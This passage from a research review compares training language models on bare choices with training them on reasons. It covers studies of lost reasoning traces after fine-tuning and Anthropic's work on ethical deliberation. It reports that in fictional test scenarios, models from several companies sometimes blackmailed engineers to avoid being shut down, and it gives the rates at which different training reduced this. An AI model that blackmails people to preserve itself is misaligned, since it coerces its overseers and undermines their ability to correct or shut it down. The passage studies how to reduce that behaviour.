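Training a model only on choices can weaken its ability to explain them, even when its predictions are accurate. *TLRD* (2026) fine-tuned models to make predictions from tables of data, and found that models trained on labels alone sometimes predicted well but almost completely lost the ability to explain their predictions. They often ignored requests for an explanation. When Gemma 3 12B did explain its answers about a set of dating profiles, it scored lower than it had before fine-tuning. One model classified someone as a student mainly because the profile mentioned a master's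 program.

Models built to reason before they answer can stop doing so after fine-tuning. For *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026), Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang fine-tuned four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions. Each question came with an explanation and an answer, but the explanation was outside the section of the response that these models reserve for reasoning. The researchers then checked how often each model still wrote a complete reasoning trace.

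For Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, the share of responses with a reasoning trace fell to zero on chemistry questions, while accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%. Llama-R1-8B lost all its traces when the training examples had no reasoning section, but kept 71% when they had an empty one. The loss could also spread to other subjects. In its default format, Qwen3-8B wrote a complete trace for only 60% of math problems. It solved 80% of the problems overall and 98% of those for which it wrote a complete trace, although those problems may have been easier.

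Twist and colleagues prevented much of the loss of reasoning traces with a simple change to the training. They included an empty reasoning section in each example but left it out of the training objective, so that the model was no longer rewarded for leaving the section blank. Three of the models then kept many more of their traces. Olmo-3-7B still often broke off partway through, and training it on traces written by GPT-5-mini made this worse.

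So a model trained on data that includes reasons may still stop reasoning before it answers. DiSorbo and colleagues' training targets put the explanation after the answer, and a reasoning model trained on them could stop producing traces in the same way. That might not reduce its accuracy, since choice-only training did as well as learned reasoning on gambles. But it would make these comparisons harder to interpret if they were repeated on the reasoning models of 2026. If the choice-only copy stopped reasoning and the reason-first copy did not, a difference between them could come from the reasons in the training data or from the reasoning before each answer.

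### Reasons for a model's own conduct

Training on reasons has also worked very well for purposes other than predicting human choices. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's efforts to improve how its models behave in fictional ethical dilemmas. In earlier tests, models from several companies had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

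Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the research, reports that training on examples of good responses reduced the rate of blackmail from 22% to 15%. When the same responses included ethical deliberation, the rate fell to 3%. A 3-million-token dataset in which the AI advised users facing ethical dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test.

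Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the advice dataset worked because it taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. They also have evidence that training on scenarios similar to the test doesn't generalize well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on such scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone in them, but in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Those models differ from Sonnet 4.5 in other ways too, which may explain some of the gap.

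The test with and without deliberation is similar in design to the comparisons in the table, and it is relevant to agents that decide on people's behalf. If a company wants an agent to follow a principle in situations nobody anticipated, training it on the principle may well work better than training it on decisions alone. The result is much weaker evidence about matching human choices, because the best rate of blackmail is zero and any reduction is an improvement. An agent that learned to bend rules in the same way could easily become more lenient than people are.

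The reasons also differ in consistency. Anthropic can write deliberation that applies the same values every time, but people give conflicting reasons for the same case, and their reasons for liking a car have little to do with their reasons for recommending a history degree. This may be why reasons seem to have helped Claude in unfamiliar situations but made Kolluri and colleagues' models worse at predicting new studies.
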